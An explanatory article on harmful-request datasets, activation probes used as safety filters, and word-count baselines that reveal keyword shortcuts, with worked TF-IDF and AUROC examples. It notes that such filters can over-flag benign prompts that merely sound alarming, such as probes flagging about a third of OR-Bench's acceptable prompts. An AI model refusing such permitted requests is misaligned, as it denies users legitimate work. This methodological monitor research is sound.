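# Keyword shortcuts in harmful-request datasets and the word-count baselines that expose them

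## Harmful-request datasets, activation probes and word-count classifiers

A harmful-request dataset is a collection of prompts that a language model should refuse, such as requests for help with fraud, weapons or hacking. Researchers use these datasets to test whether models refuse and to measure how well attacks get past refusals. If they add acceptable prompts, they can also train classifiers to tell the two kinds of request apart. A popular type is the probe, a small classifier fitted to the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes a prompt. Probes tend to score very well on these datasets, but a classifier that only counts how often each word appears in the prompt often scores nearly as well.

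A typical case pairs AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, with Alpaca, a set of ordinary ones. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on this pairing for three models, and the probes labelled between 99.0% and 99.5% of the prompts correctly. On the same splits, they trained naive Bayes classifiers, which used only counts of words and short word sequences and had no access to the language models. Across the pairings of harmful and benign collections they tried, most of these classifiers passed 95% accuracy, and the worst reached 84%. If naive Bayes can nearly match the probes, then vocabulary alone is nearly enough to predict the label, and the probes' 99% accuracy may also come from vocabulary.

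### Where the prompts come from

Most datasets of harmful requests were first built for red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find weaknesses in its safety training. Red teamers measure the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfills, and they don't need benign prompts to compute it.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) released AdvBench in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* to test an automated attack. Probe researchers reuse one part of it, a list of about 500 harmful behaviours that a language model wrote as instructions. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is more varied, with 510 behaviours, 110 of which involve images. Of the 400 text behaviours, only 200 are plain, self-contained requests; the others ask for copyrighted text or refer to an accompanying passage. Probe researchers mostly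 want the plain requests. For example, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) left out the other two kinds.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is smaller, but it matches each of its 100 harmful behaviours with a benign one on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request for a fake charity's business model with a request to describe businesses that have misused donations. Chao and colleagues included the benign requests to catch models that refuse whenever an alarming keyword appears.

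*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents StrongREJECT, a set of 313 forbidden prompts in six categories. The team checked that the major providers' models refused every one. MaliciousInstruct has 100 how-to requests, ten in each of ten categories, which include theft, tax evasion and cyberbullying (*SALSA*, 2026). Its labels are less strict than StrongREJECT's. For example, Souly and colleagues point out that GPT-4 readily answered the MaliciousInstruct question about marijuana edibles.

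*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) needs more care because annotators labelled each question-and-answer pair as a whole. The dataset has 333,963 safety annotations on about 100,000 distinct pairs, built from 16,851 prompts. A provocative question with a harmless answer counts as safe, so copying the labels onto the questions alone will mark some hostile prompts as benign.

These collections also overlap. About 18% of JailbreakBench's harmful behaviours come from AdvBench and another 27% from HarmBench and the competition that preceded it. A tenth of StrongREJECT comes from AdvBench, and HarmBench's plain requests are modelled on AdvBench. Someone who trains on one of these sets and tests on another may therefore be testing on some of the training prompts.

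Researchers usually take benign requests from datasets made for teaching models to follow instructions, most commonly Alpaca. Alpaca has 52,000 instruction examples and was released with the model of the same name, according to *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024). A typical example asks for three tips for staying healthy. Dolly, from the software company Databricks, has about 15,000 similar examples, such as a question about the difference between hardwood and softwood.

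Two further collections, XSTest and OR-Bench, include benign prompts that sound harmful. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, uses both and describes them in detail. XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that share their alarming words. For example, a question about killing a Python process (a running program) has a counterpart about killing a person. OR-Bench has a "hard" subset of 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but were classified as safe in its moderation step, along with 655 that were classified as toxic.

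Building a training set then mostly means picking one harmful and one benign collection. Wang and colleagues paired one dataset of each kind at a time, cut any large one down to 500 random prompts and kept a fifth of the prompts for testing. Others pool several sources. Arditi and colleagues drew their 128 harmful training prompts from AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and a 2023 red-teaming competition. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts in total, including jailbreaks (prompts crafted to get around a refusal) and instructions hidden in emails or web pages. After Fomin merged two near-identical sources, six of the remaining 17 were entirely malicious and five entirely benign.

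Single-class sources like these cause much of the difficulty. If every prompt from one source is harmful and every prompt from another is benign, any feature that identifies the source also identifies the label. Such features could include a frequently used verb, a typical prompt length or a tendency to start with "What is".

### What a probe reads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers, a vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 entries. It passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. Wang and colleagues write the update for token $t$ at layer $l$ as

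$$h_t^l = h_t^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_t) + \text{MLP}^l(x_t).$$

The attention term, Attn, brings in information from the token itself and the tokens before it. The MLP term is a small neural network that works on each token separately. Researchers call the running total $h$ the residual stream. Because attention includes information from earlier tokens, the vector at the last token can reflect the whole prompt, which is why many probes use it as input.

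To train a probe, a researcher runs every labelled prompt through the model, saves the residual-stream vector from one layer and fits an ordinary classifier to the saved vectors. The language model itself stays frozen. In a linear probe the classifier is just a weighted sum,

$$\text{score} = w \cdot x + b,$$

where $x$ is the saved vector, $w$ holds one learned weight for each of its entries, and $b$ is an offset. Geometrically, the probe draws a flat boundary through the space of activations and measures how far on one side of it a prompt falls. The details differ between papers. Wang and colleagues read the last token at the last layer, while Tsatsos averages the last eight tokens and picks the layer by its performance on the training prompts. Either way the method is cheap. Tsatsos puts the cost at a few hundred labelled examples and one matrix multiplication per prompt.

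A probe learns whatever features separate the two sets of training prompts, whether or not those features represent meaning. The residual stream begins as an encoding of the tokens, and some information about the words remains available in later layers. Wang and colleagues trained probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, and still reached 94% to 98% accuracy on prompts from the training collections.

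### Counting words

A word-count classifier is trained on the same prompts and labels as an activation probe but doesn't use the language model. It represents each prompt by how often each word in the vocabulary occurs in it. Logistic regression, or a similar method, then learns one weight per word. If the harmful prompts come from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, "illegally" would probably get a large positive weight and "healthy" a negative one. Most researchers use a weighted count called TF-IDF, which plays down words that occur in many prompts, and some add pairs of neighbouring words or short runs of characters.

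Word-count classifiers ignore almost all of a sentence's structure, which limits what they can learn. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) give film-review-style sentiment as a task where they fall short, since "not bad" is praise even though both words are negative. But for toxic language and jailbreaks, they found that distinctive vocabulary was enough to do well.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a particular dataset but isn't what makes a request harmful. Some shortcuts are trigger words, alarming words like "bomb" or "steal" that occur far more often in the harmful requests. Others are patterns of phrasing, as when the harmful set is full of commands and the benign set is full of questions. A shortcut can still be relevant to harm, since a prompt that contains "steal" may be rightly labelled harmful. The problem is that the word and the label go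 together far more reliably in the dataset than in real requests.

The idea of looking for shortcuts by withholding necessary information from a classifier comes from research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on only the second sentence of each pair, which should have made the task impossible. It got 67% of the labels right on one large dataset and about 53% on another, whereas always guessing the most common label would have scored about 35%. It could do this because the crowd workers who wrote the sentences had habits, such as using "nobody" or "never" to produce a contradiction.

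### AUROC and TPR at 1% FPR

Probes and word-count classifiers both give each prompt a score, and a prompt counts as harmful if its score is above a chosen threshold. Accuracy depends on that threshold and on how many harmful and benign prompts the test set contains.

AUROC avoids both problems. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three benign ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine harmful–benign pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 0.5, and 1.0 means that every harmful prompt scores higher than every benign one. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", because the area under that curve is the same number, and many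 papers shorten the name to AUC.

A good AUROC can still go with a poor filter. Most requests to a public chatbot are harmless, so an operator can afford to flag very few of them. TPR at 1% FPR measures performance under that constraint. One sets the threshold so that it flags 1% of benign prompts (the false positive rate) and then reports the share of harmful prompts it catches (the true positive rate). If the harmful and benign scores each follow a bell curve of the same width, with their centres $d'$ widths apart, both measures follow from $d'$:

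$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi(d'/\sqrt{2}), \qquad \text{TPR at 1\% FPR} = \Phi(d' - 2.33),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.95, which looks excellent, then means catching only half of the harmful prompts. At 0.99 the share is 83%. Real scores are rarely so tidy, so it is better to measure the figure than to infer it, and that takes a lot of benign prompts. On JailbreakBench's 100 benign behaviours, a 1% false positive rate is a single prompt.

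### Two claims that a probe score can support

People use probe scores to argue that a probe is a useful filter, and also to argue that the language model represents harmfulness as something distinct from the words that tend to accompany it. The same score appears to support both claims, so a paper can shift from one to the other without saying so.

Work on deployment mostly makes the filter claim. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), for example, compares probe designs by AUROC. Fomin compared probes with existing safety filters such as Meta's LlamaGuard at the same benign false positive rate, and found that the probes did better on instructions hidden in outside data and on attacks against AI agents. If a word-count classifier catches as much harm as a probe at the same false positive rate, an operator can get the same result without access to activations. The probe could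 still be useful, because the model computes its activations anyway, and even a probe that only detects keywords will catch dangerous requests in real traffic if they use dangerous-sounding words. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), however, reports that a classifier built on word statistics did significantly worse than its probe.

A filter also has to leave legitimate work alone, and benchmark scores may be a poor measure of whether it does. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) gives the example of security researchers who inspect harmful instructions to train moderation systems, and whose requests concern the same material as an attacker's. Probes often rank broad harmful and harmless collections well, but the paper treats them as detectors of risk that cannot be relied on to judge context.

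The word-count classifier is a control for the claim that a model represents harmfulness, and a high score from it seriously weakens that claim. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) states that a probe is evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it outperforms baselines that don't use the model. The relevant figure is the probe's score minus the strongest baseline's. If a probe scores 0.99 and a word-count classifier scores 0.98, the probe provides very little evidence about the model.

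A tie does not show that the model lacks the concept, though. Wang and colleagues also asked the models whether prompts were safe, and the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly. They conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use that understanding. They may well be right, but this test is weak support, since a model could also answer correctly on those datasets by relying on the vocabulary.

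A probe that beats the word-count baseline may still be relying on topic or style that word counts miss. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) found that adding a suffix to each prompt helped probes rank harmful prompts above benign ones on most of nine datasets. The paper describes the gain as a more transferable readout, not as a verified concept of harmfulness. Tsatsos's results show the difference. Probes trained on one model kept working on its successors, which is useful for building a reusable monitor, but they also flagged roughly a third of the OR-Bench prompts that merely sound dangerous.

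## Fitting a word-count baseline that gives the probe a fair test

When a probe beats a word-count classifier, the model's activations may hold information that word counts miss. But it may also be that the researcher spent a week on the probe and two minutes on the classifier. A fair baseline gets the same training prompts, the same test prompts and comparable tuning. That costs little, since fitting one to a few thousand prompts takes seconds on a laptop. The procedure is:

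1. Split the labelled prompts into training and test prompts, keep related prompts on the same side, and use this one split for both the probe and the baseline.
2. Build the vocabulary, the list of words or word sequences to count, from the training prompts alone.
3. Convert each prompt into numbers, one per vocabulary entry.
4. Fit a linear classifier to the training prompts, with a penalty on large weights. Choose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation: divide the training prompts into, say, five parts, and test each candidate strength on every part after fitting on the other four.
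5. Score the test prompts once, and compute AUROC and TPR at 1% FPR on exactly the prompts that the probe scored.

With few prompts, researchers often divide the whole dataset into parts, called folds, and use each fold in turn as the test set. They then have to rebuild the vocabulary for every fold, as Tsatsos did, because counting words over all the prompts before splitting leaks a little information about the test set. The leak becomes serious if they also use the labels of all the prompts to choose the most predictive words.

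### From words to scores

TF-IDF multiplies how often a term $t$ occurs in a prompt $d$ by a weight that is larger for rarer terms:

$$\text{tf-idf}(t,d) = \text{tf}(t,d)\left(\ln\frac{1+n}{1+\text{df}(t)} + 1\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training prompts and $\text{df}(t)$ is the number that contain $t$. This formula is the default in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. The 1s inside the fraction, called smoothing, act like an extra prompt that contains every term, so the formula never divides by zero. The final 1 keeps a term that occurs in every prompt from getting a weight of zero. The library then rescales each prompt's values to length 1 as a vector, so that long prompts don't get larger values. Many researchers also replace the count with $1+\ln(\text{tf})$, called sublinear term frequency, so that a word that occurs four times counts 2.4 times as much as one that occurs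 once.

Logistic regression turns these numbers, $x$, into a probability that the prompt is harmful:

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

It finds the weights $w$ and offset $b$ by minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}\right),$$

where $y_i$ is $+1$ for a harmful training prompt and $-1$ for a benign one. The sum grows when the classifier gets prompts wrong, and the other term grows with the size of the weights. Without that penalty the classifier would simply memorise, because the vocabulary often has more entries than there are prompts. A smaller $C$ means a stronger penalty. Some papers write the penalty as $\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$ added to the average error, as in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026). The two forms agree when $\alpha = 1/(2CN)$.

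Naive Bayes skips the optimisation and gives each word a value based on how much more common it is in harmful prompts. If $h_t$ of the $H$ harmful training prompts and $g_t$ of the $G$ benign ones contain the term, then with add-one smoothing the value is

$$\lambda(t) = \ln\frac{(h_t+1)/(H+2)}{(g_t+1)/(G+2)}.$$

When the two sets are equally large, $\lambda(t)$ is the log-odds that a prompt is harmful, given only that it contains the term. The multinomial version, which Wang and colleagues used, counts how often a term occurs instead of how many prompts contain it. A prompt's score is the sum of the values of all its words.

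### A worked example

Suppose the four harmful training prompts are "How do I steal a car", "Explain how to steal a wallet", "Write a plan to steal medicine" and "Tell me how to forge a passport". The four benign ones are "How do I wash a car", "Explain how to knit a scarf", "Write a plan to learn Spanish" and "Tell me how to bake a cake".

"Steal" occurs in three harmful prompts and no benign ones. Its smoothed inverse document frequency, the bracketed part of the TF-IDF formula, is $\ln(9/4)+1 = 1.81$. Its naive Bayes log-odds are $\ln\frac{4/6}{1/6} = \ln 4 = 1.39$, so a prompt that contains it is four times as likely to be harmful as benign. The AUROC of the rule "contains steal" is the fraction of the 16 harmful–benign pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher, with a tie counted as half. The three theft prompts score higher than all four benign prompts, which gives 12 pairs. The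 passport prompt ties with all four, which adds 2, so the AUROC is 14/16 = 0.875.

| Word | Harmful prompts with it | Benign prompts with it | Inverse document frequency | Log-odds | AUROC of "contains the word" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| steal | 3 | 0 | 1.81 | 1.39 | 0.875 |
| how | 3 | 3 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| car | 1 | 1 | 2.10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| wallet | 1 | 0 | 2.50 | 0.69 | 0.625 |

TF-IDF weights "car" above "steal", although "car" is useless for predicting the label. The weighting depends only on rarity, so the classifier has to learn which words matter. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024), which used word sequences to predict the correct answers to benchmark questions, found that TF-IDF generally lowered performance, probably because it gives less weight to frequent words that go with a particular answer. Plain counts and simple presence gave nearly identical results,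 since most useful sequences occurred only once per question. Plain counts are therefore worth trying as well as TF-IDF.

"Wallet" gets the largest TF-IDF weight in the table and a positive log-odds value, even though it occurs in only one prompt. Researchers commonly drop terms that occur in fewer than two training prompts, which here would leave "steal" as the only word whose frequency differs between the two sets. The 0.875 is also optimistic, because it was measured on the same eight prompts used to come up with the rule.

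### Which features to count

Single words are the natural starting point, and they pick up trigger words. Word pairs also capture some phrasing, such as "how to" or "what is", but they multiply the vocabulary, and with few training prompts most pairs occur too rarely to help. On XSTest's 450 prompts, adding pairs raised the AUROC of Tsatsos's baseline only from 0.679 to 0.680.

Many text-processing recipes remove stop words, which are very common words such as "how", "to" and "not". A baseline for harmful requests should keep them, because they are part of the phrasing that may distinguish the two sets. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), which classifies reports of software vulnerabilities, keeps stop words because "not" and "without" can change what a report means.

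Character sequences, usually three to five characters long, match related forms of a word. With a space added on each side, "steal" contains 12 such sequences, and "stealing" shares nine of them. A misspelled word also shares some sequences with the correct spelling, and the sequences include punctuation attached to a word, which word counters usually discard. Character sequences were the best of Tsatsos's text inputs, with an AUROC of 0.728. *Which one is more toxic?* (2022) used an automated search over settings for toxic comments, which also selected sequences of three to five characters and a vocabulary of about 30,000.

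A baseline can use prompt length and final punctuation without a vocabulary. The question mark alone can be a strong shortcut. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* uses eight such surface features, including the number of characters, words, digits, commas and capitalised words, and whether the text ends in a question mark. Harmful prompts may be longer or shorter than harmless ones, so a length baseline must use the training prompts to determine which length to treat as a sign of harm.

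Vocabulary size matters less than one might expect. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) measures how easy a safety dataset is to classify by training logistic regression on only the most predictive words and word pairs. On one jailbreak dataset, 100 of these terms gave an F1 score (which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct) of 0.90, against 0.96 for the full vocabulary of up to 20,000. If 100 terms nearly separate the classes, the dataset has strong shortcuts.

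Fitting a baseline to conversations or documents also requires choosing which text to count. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) uses a baseline that counts words and word pairs only in the latest tool output, the text that an AI agent has just received from a program or web page. A probe's activations can also reflect the earlier conversation, which could explain a performance gap between the probe and the baseline. A second baseline fitted to the whole text would show whether it does.

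### Which classifier, and how strong a penalty

Naive Bayes has almost nothing to tune and works with few examples. But it treats every feature as separate evidence, so if the vocabulary includes "steal", "to steal" and "steal a", one occurrence of "steal" can count three times. Logistic regression handles this better because it fits all the weights together. A linear support vector machine is similar, but its fit depends mainly on the prompts nearest the boundary. It also outputs a score instead of a probability, which doesn't affect an AUROC comparison because AUROC uses only the ranking.

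*Baszta* (2026) trained logistic regression and naive Bayes classifiers on word and character TF-IDF features from a Polish safety dataset. Averaged over harm categories, logistic regression scored 0.868 on validation data, and a variant of naive Bayes designed for unbalanced classes scored 0.717. But on a second dataset, naive Bayes scored higher when all the decisions were pooled, 0.690 to 0.642. Logistic regression is the better default, but naive Bayes takes so little compute that it is usually worth running too.

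The penalty needs tuning for each classifier separately, even when both use logistic regression. Tsatsos set $C=1$ for both the probe and the text baseline, but their inputs differ in scale. A TF-IDF vector has length 1, while an activation vector has a typical length of $\sqrt{4096}=64$ if each of its 4,096 entries has a standard deviation of 1. To give a prompt a score of 5, the baseline needs a weight vector of length at least 5, while the probe's can be as short as 5/64, or about 0.08. The penalty grows with the square of the weight vector's length, so it can be about 4,000 times larger for the baseline at the same score. Heavy shrinkage doesn't necessarily spoil a ranking, so the effect on AUROC may be small, but checking this requires trying other values of $C$. The vulnerability study tried 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 and kept the best on validation data. For short prompts, it makes sense to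 try higher values too.

Easy datasets create a further problem because many settings tie. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) found that with 100 training prompts per class, every value of $C$ gave their probes a cross-validated AUROC of about 1. Software that keeps the first of the tied values then picks the smallest $C$, and the probe becomes little more than the difference between the average harmful and the average benign activation. Mishra et al. instead broke ties by log-loss, the average of the error term in the logistic regression formula, for both the probes and the text baselines.

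### Published baselines and the case for running several

The baselines in the literature differ a good deal.

| Source | Features | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Counts of words, word pairs or word triples that occur in at least two prompts | Multinomial naive Bayes |
| Tsatsos | TF-IDF of words, of words and pairs, or of 3–5-character sequences; also length alone | Logistic regression, $C=1$ |
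| *Baszta* | TF-IDF of words and pairs together with 3–5-character sequences | Logistic regression; also a variant of naive Bayes |
| *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* | TF-IDF of words and pairs; also surface features, with and without topic information | Logistic regression, $C=1$ for TF-IDF |
| Mishra and colleagues | TF-IDF of words and pairs | Logistic regression, $C$ chosen by cross-validation |

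How much a weak baseline matters depends on the conclusion. Wang and colleagues argue that word counts nearly match the probes, and a better-tuned baseline could only strengthen that argument. Tsatsos argues that the probes clearly beat the text baseline on XSTest, but a stronger baseline could shrink that gap.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* used word counts for another purpose, to find and remove training examples whose labels could be predicted from a few words. The description of this filtering includes the word-count classifier's accuracy, 88.9%, and its most predictive words, such as "crisis" and "minor", but not its settings. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a better word-count classifier would have reached 95%.

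The best approach is to run several baselines, report all of them and measure the probe against the strongest. In one of the confabulation study's tests, the task was to predict whether a small model would answer obscure factual questions correctly. The probe was right 80.5% of the time, TF-IDF 75.2% and the eight surface features 83.0%, so the probe would have looked modestly better than its baseline if TF-IDF had been the only one. On the study's other tests TF-IDF sometimes did better than the surface features, so it is hard to guess the strongest baseline in advance. For harmful prompts, a reasonable minimum is logistic regression on words and pairs, logistic regression on character sequences, naive Bayes on plain counts, and a small classifier on length and punctuation.

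The baselines should use only what is in the prompt. One baseline in the same study used the category that the dataset's author had assigned to each question. On the task of detecting questions about events after the model's training data ended, that category was the answer, so the baseline scored 100%. The study rightly left this baseline out of the comparison.

### Mistakes that distort the comparison

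It is easy to make the mistake of choosing the probe's layer on the test data, by training a probe on every layer and reporting the highest test score. Even if no layer were better than the baseline, the highest of many noisy scores would look good. The best of 29 independent scores with the same true value is on average about two standard errors above that value, and the best of four is about one above. Neighbouring layers are highly correlated, so the real inflation is smaller. The confabulation study compared the best of 29 layers with the best of four baselines, and warns that margins of a couple of percentage points may reflect this selection alone.

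Tsatsos avoids the problem by choosing the layer within the training data. In each of eight rounds he set one group of prompts aside for testing. He then scored every layer on each of the other seven groups in turn, using a simple classifier fitted to the remaining six, and kept the layer with the best average. For Llama-3.1-8B the chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23 across rounds. No single layer was consistently best, so choosing by test score would leave a lot of room for luck.

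Related prompts on both sides of the split can make the baseline too strong or too weak. If two near-identical harmful requests land on opposite sides, a classifier can label the test request by recognising its wording. This can push the probe's and the baseline's scores so close to 1.0 that no gap is visible. Minimal pairs have the opposite effect on word counts, because their labels differ. If the safe question about killing a Python process is in the training set and the one about killing a person is in the test set, nearly all the words in the test question count as evidence that it is safe. The baseline can then score below 0.5, and the probe will seem to detect something that the baseline misses.

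The remedy is to assign whole groups of related prompts to the same side of the train-test split. Tsatsos merged XSTest's 18 prompt types into eight groups, each with its safe prompts and the unsafe prompts that share their alarming words. Mishra and colleagues kept together minimal pairs, rewrites and their originals, and near-duplicates, defined as prompts with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8. Jaccard similarity is the number of elements two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. A similarity threshold alone would miss many minimal pairs. "How do I steal a car" and "How do I wash a car" share five of seven distinct words, a similarity of 0.71, so whoever writes the pairs has to record which prompts belong together. The cross-validation that chooses the penalty and the layer needs the same grouping.

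The baseline and the probe must also be trained on the same number of labeled prompts. On the reworded prompts that Mishra and colleagues used for testing, the best classifier on activations from the end of the request reached an AUROC of 0.77 with 500 training prompts per class and 0.81 with 2,000. A probe trained on the larger set would therefore have an advantage over a baseline trained on the smaller one just from the extra data. The team avoided this problem by training its text classifiers on exactly the rows that the probes used.

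Even with equal labels, a probe has an advantage over a word-count classifier because the language model has already learned from its training text that "pilfer" means roughly the same as "steal". The word-count classifier needs both words to appear in its labelled prompts. With few labels, a probe could do better for this reason alone. Mishra and colleagues therefore added classifiers on sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a small separate model trained to place sentences of similar meaning close together. If a probe beats the word counts but only ties with the embeddings, its advantage probably comes from general knowledge of word meanings, which a much smaller model also has.

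## Comparing the baseline with the probe and reading the gap

The margin over the text baseline is the probe's AUROC minus that of the best word-count classifier on the same test prompts. Published margins range from almost zero to about 0.20 and depend heavily on the test prompts. One type of probe described below had a margin of 0.18 on one set of prompts and 0.03 on another.

### Datasets that leave no room for a gap

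Wang and colleagues paired seven datasets of harmful requests with four benign ones: Alpaca, Dolly and two sets of factual questions. Their probes were more than 98% accurate throughout, compared with 84% to 100% for naive Bayes.

These accuracy figures are hard to compare across pairings because the class balance varies. The team cut only the large collections to 500 prompts, so MaliciousInstruct had 100 prompts against Alpaca's 500. A classifier that calls every prompt benign gets 83% right on that pairing. An accuracy of 84% would barely beat that, but it would be respectable on a pairing of 500 with 500. AUROC would have avoided this problem.

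Counting mistakes also helps. With 500 prompts each from AdvBench and Alpaca, an 80/20 split leaves 200 for testing. A probe that is 99.5% accurate makes one mistake on them, and a naive Bayes classifier that is 95% accurate makes ten. The classifier is nearly as accurate as the probe, but it makes ten times as many mistakes. The test set is also too small to measure such low error rates well. A probe that made no mistakes on 200 prompts could still have a true error rate of about 1.5%.

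Mishra and colleagues ran into the same ceiling with AUROC. On 600 held-out prompts from their training sources, every activation-based classifier scored at least 0.998, sentence-embedding classifiers scored 0.98 to 0.99, and TF-IDF scored 0.96 to 0.98. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model that sees only the text, scored 1.000. When the text alone is enough for a perfect score, the prompts can't show whether activations add anything, so the team based its comparisons on reworded prompts.

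Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, checked how common this is in public data. They needed datasets that a probe doesn't solve immediately so they could study how probes improve with more labels. They trained probes on 26 public safety datasets, including BeaverTails, ToxicChat and OR-Bench. On 14 of these, they could properly score a word-count baseline, keeping related rows (such as turns of one conversation) in the same fold. The baseline's AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. Their probe, which read every layer of a mid-sized model, reached 0.90 or more on seven of the 14 with only 32 labels, and between 0.898 and 1.000 on all 14 with as many labels as each dataset allowed.

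Wu and Wei conclude that word counts alone separate the labels in each of the 14 datasets. That is fair for the datasets with an AUROC near 1.00 but too strong for those near 0.70. Under the bell-curve formula from the first section, an AUROC of 0.70 means catching about 6% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate. Their 32-label result is also ambiguous on its own, since a probe could learn quickly either because the wording differs between the classes or because the model represents the concept clearly. Training the word-count baseline on the same 32 labels would partly separate the two explanations.

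The same probe score can therefore be much stronger evidence about a model on some tasks than on others. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, probes on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct reached an AUROC of 0.976 for toxicity, 0.974 for jailbreaking and 0.975 for sentiment. Word counts do well on the first two tasks but worse on sentiment, so the sentiment score is much better evidence about the model.

Despite their near-identical scores, the three probes also differed in how well they transferred to another model. The study moved them to Mistral-7B, a model from another family, by matching the two models' activations on unlabelled text. The sentiment probe then scored 0.972 and the toxicity probe 0.926, but the jailbreak probe's score fell to 0.669.

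### Small differences in AUROC near 1.0

The closer AUROC is to 1, the more separation a given increase represents. If scores follow bell curves, an increase from 0.90 to 0.91 moves the harmful and benign scores 0.08 standard deviations further apart, while an increase from 0.98 to 0.99 moves them 0.39 further apart. The second increase raises the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false positive rate from 72% to 83%. For this reason, Wu and Wei plot the error, 1 − AUROC, on a logarithmic scale, where going from 0.98 to 0.99 appears as a halving of the error.

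*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) measures both quantities on 12 small models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. Each classifier was fitted to 100 prompts from AdvBench and 100 from Alpaca. It was then tested on unused prompts from those two sources, harmful prompts from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and the safe prompts from XSTest. The table gives averages over the 12 models for three ways of fitting a classifier, and the result for a deployed safety classifier. The last column is the share that the bell-curve formula predicts from the AUROC.

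| Classifier | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at 1% FPR | Bell-curve prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction fitted to maximise an approximate AUROC | 0.982 | 80% | 74% |
| Difference between the average harmful and benign activation | 0.975 | 71% | 67% |
| Angle between a prompt's activation and a fitted direction | 0.962 | 61% | 57% |
| Deployed safety classifier with 9 billion parameters | 0.94 | 30% | 45% |

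The first two classifiers differ by only 0.007 in AUROC, but the first misses 20% of harmful prompts and the second 29%. The formula gets the order right, but it is 15 percentage points too optimistic for the deployed classifier. The difference in the share of harmful prompts caught was even larger when Llorente-Saguer applied a direction fitted to the base version of Google's Gemma-3 to the instruction-tuned version. That direction had an AUROC of 0.922 and caught 17.5%, while a direction fitted to the tuned version had an AUROC of 0.979 and caught 75.1%.

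A probe and a word-count baseline can have nearly equal AUROCs but very different miss rates at a low false positive rate. If the scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 misses 17% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate, while a baseline with an AUROC of 0.97 misses 37%. Anyone who says that word counts match a probe should report both the AUROC and the miss rate at a low false positive rate.

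Small differences can also be noise. With 100 harmful and 100 benign test prompts, an AUROC of 0.98 has a standard error of about 0.01. Because both classifiers score the same prompts, a paired bootstrap is the right way to test the difference. In each round, one draws a new test set at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, and records the difference between the two AUROCs. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of these differences give an interval for the gap. Checking whether the classifiers' separate intervals overlap is less sensitive, because it ignores that some prompts are hard for both.

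### Prompts that share their alarming words

Tsatsos tested a probe where trigger words should be of little use. He ran the comparison on XSTest with the grouped train-test splits described in the previous section. He used four base models, which had learned to predict text but hadn't yet had chat training.

The best word-count baseline reached an AUROC of 0.728, while prompt length alone scored 0.508, almost exactly chance. The four probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931. Each probe beat the best baseline in all eight groups, though the eight results are not independent because any two rounds of testing shared most of their training prompts.

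He then trained each probe and each text classifier once on all 450 XSTest prompts and tested them on OR-Bench, using its toxic prompts as the harmful set and its alarming but acceptable prompts as the benign set. The baseline's score fell to 0.640.

| Base model | Probe AUROC on XSTest | Margin | Probe AUROC on OR-Bench | Margin | Alarming but benign OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
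| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.149 | 0.747 | 0.11 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.179 | 0.669 | 0.03 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.171 | 0.702 | 0.06 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.203 | 0.840 | 0.20 | 29% |

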